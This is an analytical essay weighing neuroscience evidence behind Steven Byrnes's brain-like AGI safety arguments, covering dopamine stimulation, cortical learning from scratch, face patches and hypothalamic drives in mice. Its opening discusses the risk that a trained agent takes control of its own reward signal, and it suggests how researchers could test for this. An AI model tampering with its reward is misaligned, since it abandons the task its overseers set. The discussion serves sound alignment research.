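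The claim that a trained agent will want reward itself matters because such an agent might take control of its own reward signal instead of doing its job. Some animal experiments seem to support the claim. Schultz and colleagues mention rats that press a bar to stimulate pathways linked to dopamine neurons, often in preference to food and sex. Steinberg's rats learned to switch on the laser by poking their noses into a hole. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review, reports that monkeys came to prefer a picture that led to juice plus dopamine stimulation over one that led to juice alone.

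But the animals in these experiments had already experienced the stimulation many times. If a burst of dopamine strengthens whatever behavior preceded it, a rat that receives one after pressing a bar will press the bar more, whether or not it wants dopamine. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to tamper with its teaching signal if tampering is reinforced during training, but not that ordinary training with food makes a rat want dopamine and act on that want at the first opportunity.

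Stimulating dopamine neurons also differs from supplying reward. If dopamine signals the prediction error, the electrode or laser changes the error (δ) but not the reward (r). A natural reward stops producing an error once the animal predicts it, so its learned value levels off. If a drug or an electrode forces a positive error that no prediction can cancel, the value of whatever leads to it keeps rising. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory that explains addiction this way, though it remains disputed. A rat that prefers the bar to food may do so because stimulation has corrupted its learning rule, which is a different problem from an agent that understands its reward signal and sets out to control it.

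Greenstreet's mice are evidence against the claim in its most general form, since training left them partly with a habit that no longer depended on reward. Reinforcement learning can produce habits, a liking for particular things such as sugar, or a desire for the reward signal, and the learning rule alone does not determine which. An agent that plans well might also work out that it could control its reward before ever doing so, which no dopamine experiment has tested. Rats can't be tested for this because they learn what the bar does only by pressing it, but AI researchers can tell a trained agent about a way to raise its own reward that it has never tried and observe whether the agent uses it.

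## Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes says that reward accounts for every human motive. This can be true only if the parts of the brain that learn contain no innate motives. He also makes a stronger claim about the cortex, that it contains nothing useful until it learns. Much of the evidence on this claim comes from experiments on a different question, which is how far the brain can adapt to blindness, deafness or injury.

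### What Byrnes claims

Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its early output helps the animal no more often than chance, and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. He compares it to an artificial neural network whose weights, the strengths of its connections, start at random values. He also compares it to memory, because the hippocampus stores memories but contains none until the animal has experienced something. Byrnes thinks the rest of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum also learn from scratch.

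Genes can still determine a lot, including the rules by which connections change, the rules for producing output, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. None of this has to be simple. The cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense.

The hypothesis also allows innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one. The rest of its brain learns by trial and error to produce songs that the brainstem recognises as good. Most people would call the resulting song innate, although the part of the brain that produces it learned to sing from scratch.

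Learning from scratch is also different from plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it has won several fights. That circuit changes with experience, but it works from the start and adjusts something like a single number, a tally of wins.

Byrnes accepts that learning may begin in the womb, and suggests that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might serve as practice data for the visual cortex. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any organisation found at birth to earlier learning.

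### Why alignment arguments use it

An AI that learns from scratch stores its knowledge in a vast structure that nobody has labelled. If its programmers want it to cure Alzheimer's disease, they must attach its motives to a concept in that structure, or to one it hasn't formed yet. Byrnes argues that the same problem arose in evolution with the desire for descendants. In his view, genes cannot attach a reaction to a learned concept, so simpler signals had to train the cortex instead.

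Shard theory starts from a similar premise. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, describes a newborn as having hardwired reward circuits beneath a randomly initialised neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), attributes the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who think human values are "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, reward circuits respond and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, which makes similar thoughts more likely around friends.

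Turner sets out the genetic part of the argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Genes can wire a detector to the retina because its cells are in predictable places, so people could have an innate response to cute faces. But the concept of death will probably form in a different set of neurons in each person. Turner concludes that genes can't build a circuit that fires at the thought of death, or one that rewards people for thinking about their families. He puts the chance that the genome can detect several interesting mental events of this kind at about 3 percent.

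Pope and Turner are more hopeful than Byrnes about what learning from scratch implies for alignment. If fairly simple reward circuits and ordinary experience usually produce people who care about others, developers may not need to specify human values in detail. They could instead choose training signals that lead an AI to learn decent values, much as children do. Byrnes replies, in effect, that nobody knows how to write those signals. Both views are compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch, because they differ over how complicated the innate reward signals are.

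### Giving the cortex different signals

If an area of cortex is born with content for one job, it should do badly when it receives the signals for another. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on day-old ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to visual signals. Patches of it responded most to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do, and its internal connections had come to resemble those of visual cortex.

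The researchers later trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets could still recognise light after the researchers destroyed the usual visual route to the cortex, but they largely lost this ability when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed instead.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think other researchers have overinterpreted them. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require a map of angles. The auditory and visual cortex are also built alike, so the auditory cortex may have applied its normal processing to a new input, as Sur's own team had suggested. Nobody knows whether the same surgery would work on the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

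Byrnes can accept this interpretation with little change to his view. It resembles cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, which he uses as evidence for learning from scratch. He argues that if one algorithm handles vision, language and planning, learning must make the areas different. The transformer, a type of artificial neural network, can likewise produce text, images or music depending on its training. Byrnes accepts that the cortex varies, citing a map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas, but he treats the differences between them as differences in settings and wiring.

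His inference from uniformity has a gap, though, because all areas could run the same algorithm but start with different weights set by evolution, like partly trained artificial networks. Engineers routinely retrain such networks on new data, so we would expect a ferret's auditory cortex to learn to respond to light on this view too. The experiment is evidence against innate content so rigid that it can only handle sound, but it hardly helps decide whether the cortex starts untrained or partly trained.

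People who are blind from birth provide a similar test without surgery. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their Braille errors. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand. Magnetic pulses also affect regions beyond their target.

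Later studies found that the visual areas that respond to touch and sound in blind people are mostly the higher ones, and some of these respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas also seem to keep their specialities. An area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. In another part of the visual cortex, sounds from different kinds of objects produced activity patterns in blind people that resembled those produced by pictures in sighted people.

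Experiments on deaf cats add causal evidence. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. They lost this advantage when researchers cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, temporarily shutting it down. In cats deafened at eight days old, cooling another such area almost eliminated their ability to turn towards things they saw on the side opposite the cooled area. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, which receives sound first, had no significant effect on vision. The areas that normally locate sounds had come to locate things by sight.

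Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex never acquires a truly new function, even early in life, and that experience only strengthens or weakens what is already there. They apply this to a famous experiment from the 1960s, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut and found months later that most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. In a normal kitten, many of these neurons respond to both eyes, so the open eye may have only strengthened connections it already had, although textbooks describe the change as a takeover.

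They argue against pluripotency, the idea that a young area of cortex could take on almost any function. Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch doesn't depend on that idea. An artificial network that starts with random weights can also learn only what its inputs, outputs and layout allow, and he accepts that genes fix all of these in the cortex. An auditory area that can learn to locate things but not to recognise them might therefore still learn from scratch.

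Circuits that work without the relevant experience are a bigger problem for Byrnes. Makin and Krakauer describe children born with dense cataracts whose sight surgeons restored when they were as old as 12. The children could see something immediately, and they experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. Some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, so Makin and Krakauer also cite a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity. But the main visual centre of a fish corresponds to the superior colliculus in the mammalian brainstem, which Byrnes already regards as innate.

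Newer evidence comes from people born without one hand. According to *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* (2022), their lips and tongue activate the cortical area that would have served the missing hand more than the area for the intact hand. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (2026) compared children aged five to seven with adults over 25. The map of the entire body had already changed in the children and was still changed in the adults. A model in which the brain automatically rebalances its activity after losing an input could account for the overall shift, while learning from use explained part of the variation between people. These maps evidently settle early, but even the youngest children had had five years to learn, so the study cannot show what the cortex contained before any learning.

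### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

A more direct approach is to withhold one kind of experience from birth and see whether the corresponding part of the cortex develops. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) did this with faces in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Adult monkeys have several face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. Many researchers had thought the patches were innate because they are in much the same places in every animal.

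Arcaro and colleagues raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and daily play with people, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The team then scanned the three monkeys, along with four raised normally, as they looked at pictures.

The normally raised monkeys all had clear face patches by 200 days of age, while the face-deprived ones had weak, inconsistent patches or none. With voxels that responded selectively to objects left out, the average correlation between scans in the pattern of face responses was 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprived monkeys' visual systems were otherwise in good order, with areas for scenes and bodies in the usual places. These monkeys had seen plenty of hands, and their hand areas were somewhat larger than normal, averaging 311 voxels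 compared with 202.

This result is strong for such a small experiment because the deficit was specific. It agrees with *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017), which followed four normally raised infants and found that their selectivity for faces emerged over the first months of life. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) reports that even after the deprived monkeys began to see faces, their face-selective areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

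Arcaro and colleagues think the patches form in the same places in every monkey because of an innate map. At birth, the visual cortex already has a layout that matches the retina, with some parts devoted to the centre of gaze and others to the edges. Infant monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly stimulate the part of the map for central vision, and that part learns to recognise them. If this is right, genes determine roughly where knowledge of faces will be stored without containing any of it. Byrnes can count the map as part of the wiring plan, although a stricter critic might call it useful content.

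In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces with their fingers, and part of the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area, responded selectively to the faces. This selectivity can therefore develop without sight, but it may still require experience, because blind people know their own faces by touch and may have felt other people's.

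The evidence also conflicts on whether monkeys are born with an interest in faces. The deprived monkeys in Arcaro and colleagues' study did not look at faces more than at other things. But *Face processing in animal models* (2024) describes a preference for faces in Japanese macaques that had seen none for several months, and similar findings in three-week-old rhesus monkeys. An early preference might fade without practice, which would fit both results.

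A face-selective area in an animal that had never seen a face would not prove that the animal's genes contain a template for faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) reports that an artificial network trained without faces still developed a face module. General experience with objects can apparently be enough to produce one.

### What newborn animals can do

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that learning only adds to it. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. In his best example, related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He also argues that a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level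 at birth will outcompete one that performs at 50 percent, unless learning eventually makes the second one better.

Byrnes can accept nearly all of this, because he thinks innate behaviour comes from the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes them run. Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. This is fair for most of Zador's examples. But Zador also mentions cells in the hippocampus that begin to mark places when a rat pup first explores outside the nest, and he suggests that innate circuits for faces and language guide learning in the cortex. The hippocampus example is hard to classify, because the rat is innately ready to form a map but has to learn the map. The experiment with masked carers seems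 to weaken his face example.

Byrnes supports his claim with two works on human infants. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control how newborns perceive and move. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes on that role slowly over the first year and beyond. This would explain how a newborn could prefer faces before its cortex had learned anything. But the cortex might already contain useful information that it cannot yet use to control movement, so its slow takeover is only moderate evidence that it learns from scratch.

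Even simple observations of infants are unreliable. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music, so they may be reacting to anything interesting. And a three-month-old who shows a skill has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn it.

A clearer test would be to silence part of the cortex in a newborn animal and see whether the animal loses a useful behaviour it had no chance to practise, even in the womb. Losing the behaviour would mean that part of the cortex had not learned it from scratch. Byrnes's hypothesis would gain considerable support if every such behaviour survived.

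### What fits in a genome

People sometimes argue that the brain must learn from scratch because the genome is too small to describe it. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At just one bit each, a list of them would need:

100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 17,000 times the capacity of the genome

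One bit per synapse is an underestimate, because the list must also identify the neurons each synapse connects. Zador calculates that picking one target out of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. The list would then be roughly 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else. A genome can hold such a list only for a very small nervous system, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

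But genes can specify wiring rules instead of listing every synapse. Suppose a million neurons form a square grid and each connects to its four nearest neighbours. Listing the 4 million connections at 20 bits each would take 80 million bits, but the rule fits in one line. Zador uses the size of the genome to argue that evolution encodes innate abilities as compact wiring rules.

A grid does nothing interesting, so the harder question is whether compact rules can build a circuit with a skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a label, and used a much smaller network as its "genome". The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. The procedure was as follows:

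1. Train the large network on a task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's connection strengths as well as it can.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one's output, and repeat.

At the end, the researchers tested a large network built entirely by the small one, before the large network had any training of its own. Random guessing would be correct 10 percent of the time in each task.

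| Task | Large network relative to its "genome" | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times larger | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times larger | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92 times larger | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths in the digit network, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had encoded a skill and not just a sensible range of values. But the skill was narrow, and rules evolved for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Among rules evolved for photographs, those for the first two layers, which handle simple visual features, helped the network learn to read house numbers, while those for the last two layers slowed its learning. If the cortex does have built-in content, simple features useful for many tasks are the most likely kind.

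So a small genome doesn't imply that the cortex learns from scratch. This experiment doesn't show that the cortex has extensive innate content either, because a ratio of a thousand is still far below 17,000, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not intend their method to be a realistic model of brain development.

Byrnes has a better, related argument that relies on wiring that really is random. In several parts of the brain, large numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes thinks the exact set of nearby signals each cell receives is random, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent wiring. If the mixing is random, the meaning of a given cell's activity can't be built into later stages in advance, so they have to learn it.

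This is persuasive for the fly's mushroom body and fairly persuasive for the cerebellum, although Byrnes admits he has no direct evidence of randomness there. It is weaker for the visual cortex, where neighbouring inputs come from neighbouring points on the retina from birth. Mixing a few dozen of them at random would therefore leave most of the layout intact.

### Who accepts the hypothesis

Byrnes finds it hard to say how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked an experienced researcher for an up-to-date reference, he was pointed to a 25-year-old book.

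The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch. Byrnes expects Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the neocortex, to agree with most of the hypothesis. He considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, the closest match in the literature. He thinks the opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains many innate specialised modules; Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human reasoning; and the researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining". Most of these placements are his guesses based on people's general outlook, so they are a poor guide to what a survey of specialists would find.

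Byrnes is quite confident in the hypothesis, mainly because he has assumed it for years and kept finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That is some evidence for it, but a flexible hypothesis can produce satisfying explanations even when it is wrong. His is fairly flexible, since it allows any innate wiring plan, any learning rule and learning before birth.

### How much the alignment arguments need

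Byrnes's warning about AI does not depend on whether the cortex learns from scratch. Developers usually start artificial networks from random weights, so the problem of attaching motives to unlabelled concepts arises either way.

His claim that all human desires come from the reward function requires only a weaker version of the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* presents the cortex without its steering signals as able to model the world but not to want anything. That could be true even if the cortex had innate maps of the body, edge detectors or a template for faces, because none of these is a desire. An innate circuit in the cortex that made an inexperienced animal pursue something without any signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem would refute it. The experiments above tested perception and movement and did not look for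 such a circuit, so they provide very little evidence about whether the cortex has motives of its own.

The plan to copy human social instincts has less room for error, because developers would also have to copy any innate circuit in the cortex that these instincts rely on, such as one that helped infants recognise a parent, even if the circuit itself produced no motivation.

Turner's argument depends on whether genes can predict where a concept will form. He says in a note to *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that values could be out of the genome's reach even if the cortex did not learn from scratch. He considers the possibility that concepts form in similar places in everyone, but rejects it because people blind from birth develop "dramatically different functional areas". The studies that Makin and Krakauer collected suggest the opposite, since areas for bodies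 and other categories are in much the same places in blind and sighted people.

Face patches challenge Turner and Byrnes's view that it is very hard for genes to make an innate reaction depend on learned knowledge. If Arcaro and colleagues are right, monkeys learn to recognise faces, but the knowledge ends up in a predictable place. Without specifying what a face looks like, genes could therefore connect that place to the hypothalamus by nerve fibres, which would carry a rough signal that a face is present. Turner and Byrnes's argument remains much stronger for abstract concepts such as justice or cheating, because these have no known fixed location.

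Predictions about brain-like AI depend more on whether a cortex-like algorithm could learn from scratch than on whether the human cortex does. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes asks whether a program that did everything useful the cortex does, for the same reasons, might be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. If innate content only gives the cortex a head start, developers could replace it with more training, so a brain-like AI could learn from scratch even if no human brain does.

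## Innate drives in the hypothalamus

Byrnes traces every human motive to a reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The best evidence that these structures hold innate drives comes from mice. Neuroscientists can switch a single type of cell in the mouse hypothalamus on or off, and switching on some types makes the animal eat, look after pups or seek company. There is much less evidence that human desires for friendship and justice come from such cells.

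### Hunger

The arcuate nucleus, a small area at the base of the hypothalamus, contains AgRP neurons, named after a molecule they produce. They become more active when an animal goes without food. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of them with light made untrained mice eat voraciously within minutes. The light made the mice eat rather than drink.

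Later recordings showed that the neurons stop firing within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, so it was unclear how they could drive eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested whether activity before food appeared was enough. They stimulated the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast, even the first time. A single minute of stimulation raised average intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams.

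The mice also worked for food after the light went off. In a test where each pellet required more lever presses than the last, they pressed the food lever 223 times on average and an inactive lever 28 times. Neurons that triggered only chewing would not have this effect, so these cells seem to produce a motive, which the mouse satisfies with whatever action it has learned.

Adult mice stop eating and die if researchers destroy the AgRP neurons in their hypothalamus. *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* found that mice fed through a stomach tube survived and kept gaining weight, which suggests that the mice without tube feeding starved. But destroying the same neurons in newborn mice has little effect, according to *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa*, probably because the developing brain compensates. Other cells can also drive eating. In *Identification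 of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding*, activating similar cells in the hindbrain made adult mice overeat even after researchers had destroyed their hypothalamic AgRP neurons soon after birth.

### Parenting

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while fathers and most females look after them. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, looked for neurons active during care. In the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, they found many that produced a molecule called galanin.

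They then used a toxin to destroy an average of about 60 percent of the galanin neurons there. Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons stopped caring for pups and became more likely to attack them. Of 14 males with losses that large, only 2 behaved like fathers three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Destroying a similar share of another cell type in the same area had no effect on parenting.

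Wu and colleagues used light to activate the galanin neurons of six virgin males whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. With the light on, they often groomed the pups.

But grooming was the only parental behaviour the light produced. The males did not build nests or carry pups back to them. Stimulated fathers groomed more but spent less time crouching over their young. The light also reduced fighting between adult males. The galanin neurons are a mixed group, since only about a quarter of them were active when females cared for pups. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, later found that the neurons form separate pools that send fibres to different places and affect different parts of parenting.

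Wu and colleagues also found that many virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, cared for pups instead of attacking them. Males evidently have the circuits for parenting before they become fathers, but signals from this organ normally suppress those circuits.

### The need for company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult sister mice for up to five days and measured how much they interacted when reunited. In all six strains, longer separation led to more contact. In the strain they studied most closely, an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

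Two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus followed this cycle. "Isolation" neurons were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when its companion returned, and "reunion" neurons did the opposite. When Liu and colleagues activated the isolation neurons in mice that lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber where light activated these neurons, so the state seems unpleasant. Silencing these neurons in isolated mice reduced contact at reunion.

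Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact, as if they had already had enough. Silencing the neurons did not prolong contact, though it should have if they signal that the need is satisfied. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of the neurons, or that the brain has other ways to send this signal.

The need for social contact depends heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider sought as much contact afterwards as mice kept alone. But isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while a bare tunnel had no effect. In a related test, running through cloth reduced activity in more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons, although the researchers recorded only 15. Mice of a less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth.

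The circuit therefore seems to respond to gentle touch whether or not another mouse benefits, which makes it a poor model for an AI that is supposed to care about people. A robot with a copy of the circuit would seek contact, but soft fabric might satisfy that drive as well as a person would.

### Why intervention is stronger evidence than imaging

Wu's team controlled the light and tested the same males with pups while it was on and while it was off. Attacks fell from 95 percent of trials without the light to 11 percent with it. The smell of pups cannot explain the drop because it was present in both conditions. Nor can the light itself, because control males without the light-sensitive protein behaved much the same whether it was on or off. Recording the neurons alone could not have ruled out the possibility that the smell separately caused both the neural activity and the grooming. Brain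 imaging has the same limitation because researchers measure the activity without controlling it.

Activating neurons can show that they are able to produce a behaviour, and removing them can show that the behaviour normally depends on them. In adults, activating the hunger neurons causes eating and removing them disrupts it, but removing them in newborns does not.

However, a causal role does not prove that a drive is innate. Chen's mice had been eating all their lives, and Liu's had grown up with their sisters, so learning could have shaped both drives. The virgin males are better evidence of innateness because they had never cared for pups and normally attacked them.

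### Byrnes's three reasons

Byrnes's reasons for tracing human friendship and justice to similar cells concern AI algorithms, rodents and philosophy.

His AI example is MuZero, the game-playing program that would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This shows that such a program needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. Suppose an agent's only reward is food, and each day it can either share with a partner or cheat. If both share, each gets 3 units. An agent that cheats gets 5 units that day, but the partner then stops sharing and both get 1 unit a day forever. If each day's delay reduces the value of food by a tenth, the two choices are worth:

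- always sharing: 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30
- cheating now: 5 + 0.9 × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 14

The agent will learn to share, although its reward function never mentions the partner. If it knew it would never meet the partner again, it would cheat, because cheating earns a reward of 5 and sharing earns 3. Byrnes is therefore right that designers can't rely on a selfish reward to make an AI kind when kindness doesn't benefit the AI. But people may help strangers because a habit of sharing has carried over to a situation where it doesn't benefit them, and the MuZero example cannot rule this out.

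Systems can also learn without reward. A language model can learn to argue for justice by predicting human text, before any training with rewards. Byrnes replies in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that this kind of imitation, in which observations turn directly into behaviour, is unlike anything in biology. He thinks people imitate others because they find it rewarding. This claim about people may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

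His second reason is that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting and sociability as well as aggression. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says this makes it more plausible that all innate social reactions work this way, including human ones. The mouse results refute the idea that the hypothalamus handles only bodily needs such as food and water. They are also some evidence that human parental affection has a similar source, since all mammals must rear their young.

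The experiments on parenting circuits in mice are very weak evidence for Byrnes's claim that the human sense of justice comes from the hypothalamus, because mice would need these circuits whether or not he is right. Suppose the chance of finding them is 95 percent if he is right and 85 percent if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so finding them raises a 50 percent probability that he is right to only 53 percent. The experiments also didn't test anything similar to a sense of justice, which involves recognising that someone has broken a rule and often caring about people one has never met.

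Byrnes's third reason is Hume's law. He argues that a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would contain only facts about what is, from which no "ought" follows. But Hume's law concerns which statements follow logically from others, and a desire is not a statement. People can acquire desires without deducing them, as when a drug makes someone want more of it.

The useful part of this reason is the claim that learning to predict does not by itself produce goals. This claim is about algorithms, so it largely repeats the point about MuZero. It is also not evidence about where innate drives are located, because an innate circuit in the cortex that made people like babies would satisfy Hume's law equally well.

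In a related argument, Byrnes asks why a hunger striker cares about freedom and not, say, about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. Any answer can be met with another "why", so eventually something must simply feel good or bad, and he concludes that this feeling comes from an innate drive. But a motive can become basic through learning, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and ends up running for its own sake. Byrnes could reply that innate rewards made the person enjoy running. That is probably true, but experience and culture also helped form the motive.

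In Byrnes's own model, a learned predictor estimates how good a thought is, and the steering subsystem either uses that estimate or overrides it. Byrnes agrees that when it uses the estimate, basically all the information guiding the choice comes from the learning subsystem. An adult's commitment to justice could therefore depend almost entirely on learned content from moment to moment, even if innate drives shaped it in childhood. The claim that all motives derive from innate drives is then about a person's development, which makes it much harder to test than a claim about what the hypothalamus is doing now.

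### Culture and constructed emotions

Critics of Byrnes's view can point out that moral beliefs differ widely between societies. A child adopted into another society usually grows up with that society's views on what is fair, so differences in the hypothalamus cannot explain why societies disagree. Even if everyone has an innate desire for approval, that desire may lead children to condemn slavery in one century and accept it in another, so knowing about the desire is not enough to predict the belief.

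All this is compatible with Byrnes's view that a desire to be liked is one reason people follow norms. Culture also depends on innate drives, since praise cannot teach a child who does not care about it. But the two accounts lead to different advice for AI designers. If culture supplies most of the moral content, a brain-like AI with a human desire for approval would adopt the standards of whoever it wanted to please, and its upbringing would matter as much as its reward function.

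Panksepp and Barrett disagree about what innate circuits produce. Panksepp's best evidence for inherited emotional systems came from electrically stimulating the lower parts of the brain. This produces organised emotional behaviour, such as rage, and animals will work to turn the current on or off, which suggests that they feel something. Young rats also still play after their cortex is removed.

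Barrett accepts that animals have innate circuits for actions such as freezing and fleeing, but she denies that a circuit for freezing is a circuit for fear. A frightened person may freeze, run, attack or laugh, and no single pattern of heart rate, facial expression or brain activity appears every time. In her account, the brain uses concepts learned from experience to interpret general bodily feelings. A tight stomach may be experienced as hunger, dread or longing, depending on the situation and the concepts the person has learned.

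The mouse experiments partly support each side. Destroying the galanin neurons impaired every aspect of parenting that Wu and colleagues measured, as expected if these neurons are part of a system for care. Activating them produced only grooming, which is more like the effect of a circuit for one action. Liu's isolation neurons fit Panksepp's view better, because they coordinate several parts of a state. Stimulating their fibres to one area made mice avoid a place, and stimulating their fibres to another reduced eating. But no experiment on mice can show whether the animals feel anything like human loneliness.

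Byrnes's view is closer to Barrett's than his emphasis on innate drives suggests. In *Two subsystems*, he says nobody should expect innate circuits to match English emotion words one to one. If Barrett is right, engineers could copy a circuit that makes some situations pleasant or unpleasant, but they could not copy all of compassion, because the AI would have to learn much of it.

### Evidence from people

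The human evidence is strongest for hunger. Children with tumours near the hypothalamus often become extremely hungry and gain a lot of weight, especially if the tumour or the surgery damages the hypothalamus itself. A few people are born unable to make leptin, a hormone from fat cells that reduces the activity of AgRP neurons. They are constantly hungry from infancy, and leptin injections bring their appetite close to normal.

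Evidence about social drives is much weaker. Hypothalamic damage sometimes causes outbursts of rage, but it also disturbs hormones and sleep, which can change behaviour too. In a few patients with violent outbursts that drugs did not control, surgeons have implanted electrodes that deliver a weak current to the hypothalamus, a treatment called deep brain stimulation. They reported fewer outbursts in most patients, but usually had no control group.

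These electrodes also affect many types of cell. In 2008 Clement Hamani and colleagues described a man who received hypothalamic stimulation for obesity and suddenly, vividly remembered a scene from years before. The current had probably reached the fornix, a bundle of fibres involved in memory that passes through the hypothalamus. If a patient became friendlier during stimulation, researchers could not easily tell which cells were responsible.

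A person born without the relevant cells would be no easier to interpret, because the experiments on newborn mice suggest that such a person might develop normally by using other circuits.

Atlases of cell types offer indirect evidence. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone mentions a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as support for Byrnes, because a collection of specific instincts should need many specialised parts, while a general learning system should not. Siletti and colleagues also found great variety in the human midbrain and hindbrain. But these regions control breathing, temperature, blood pressure and hormones, so they would need many cell types even without social drives. Atlases could be more useful as a guide to where to look. Liu and colleagues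 identified genes active in their two groups of neurons, so researchers can check whether people have similar cells.

### A proposed circuit for compassion

To copy a social drive, a designer would need to know what triggers it, how it becomes attached to learned concepts of other people, and what reward it produces. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, proposes answers to all three. To explain how innate circuits could react to a learned fact such as "my friend has lost her job", he suggests the following mechanism:

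1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of another person".
2. Learned predictors come to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks of a friend who is not there.
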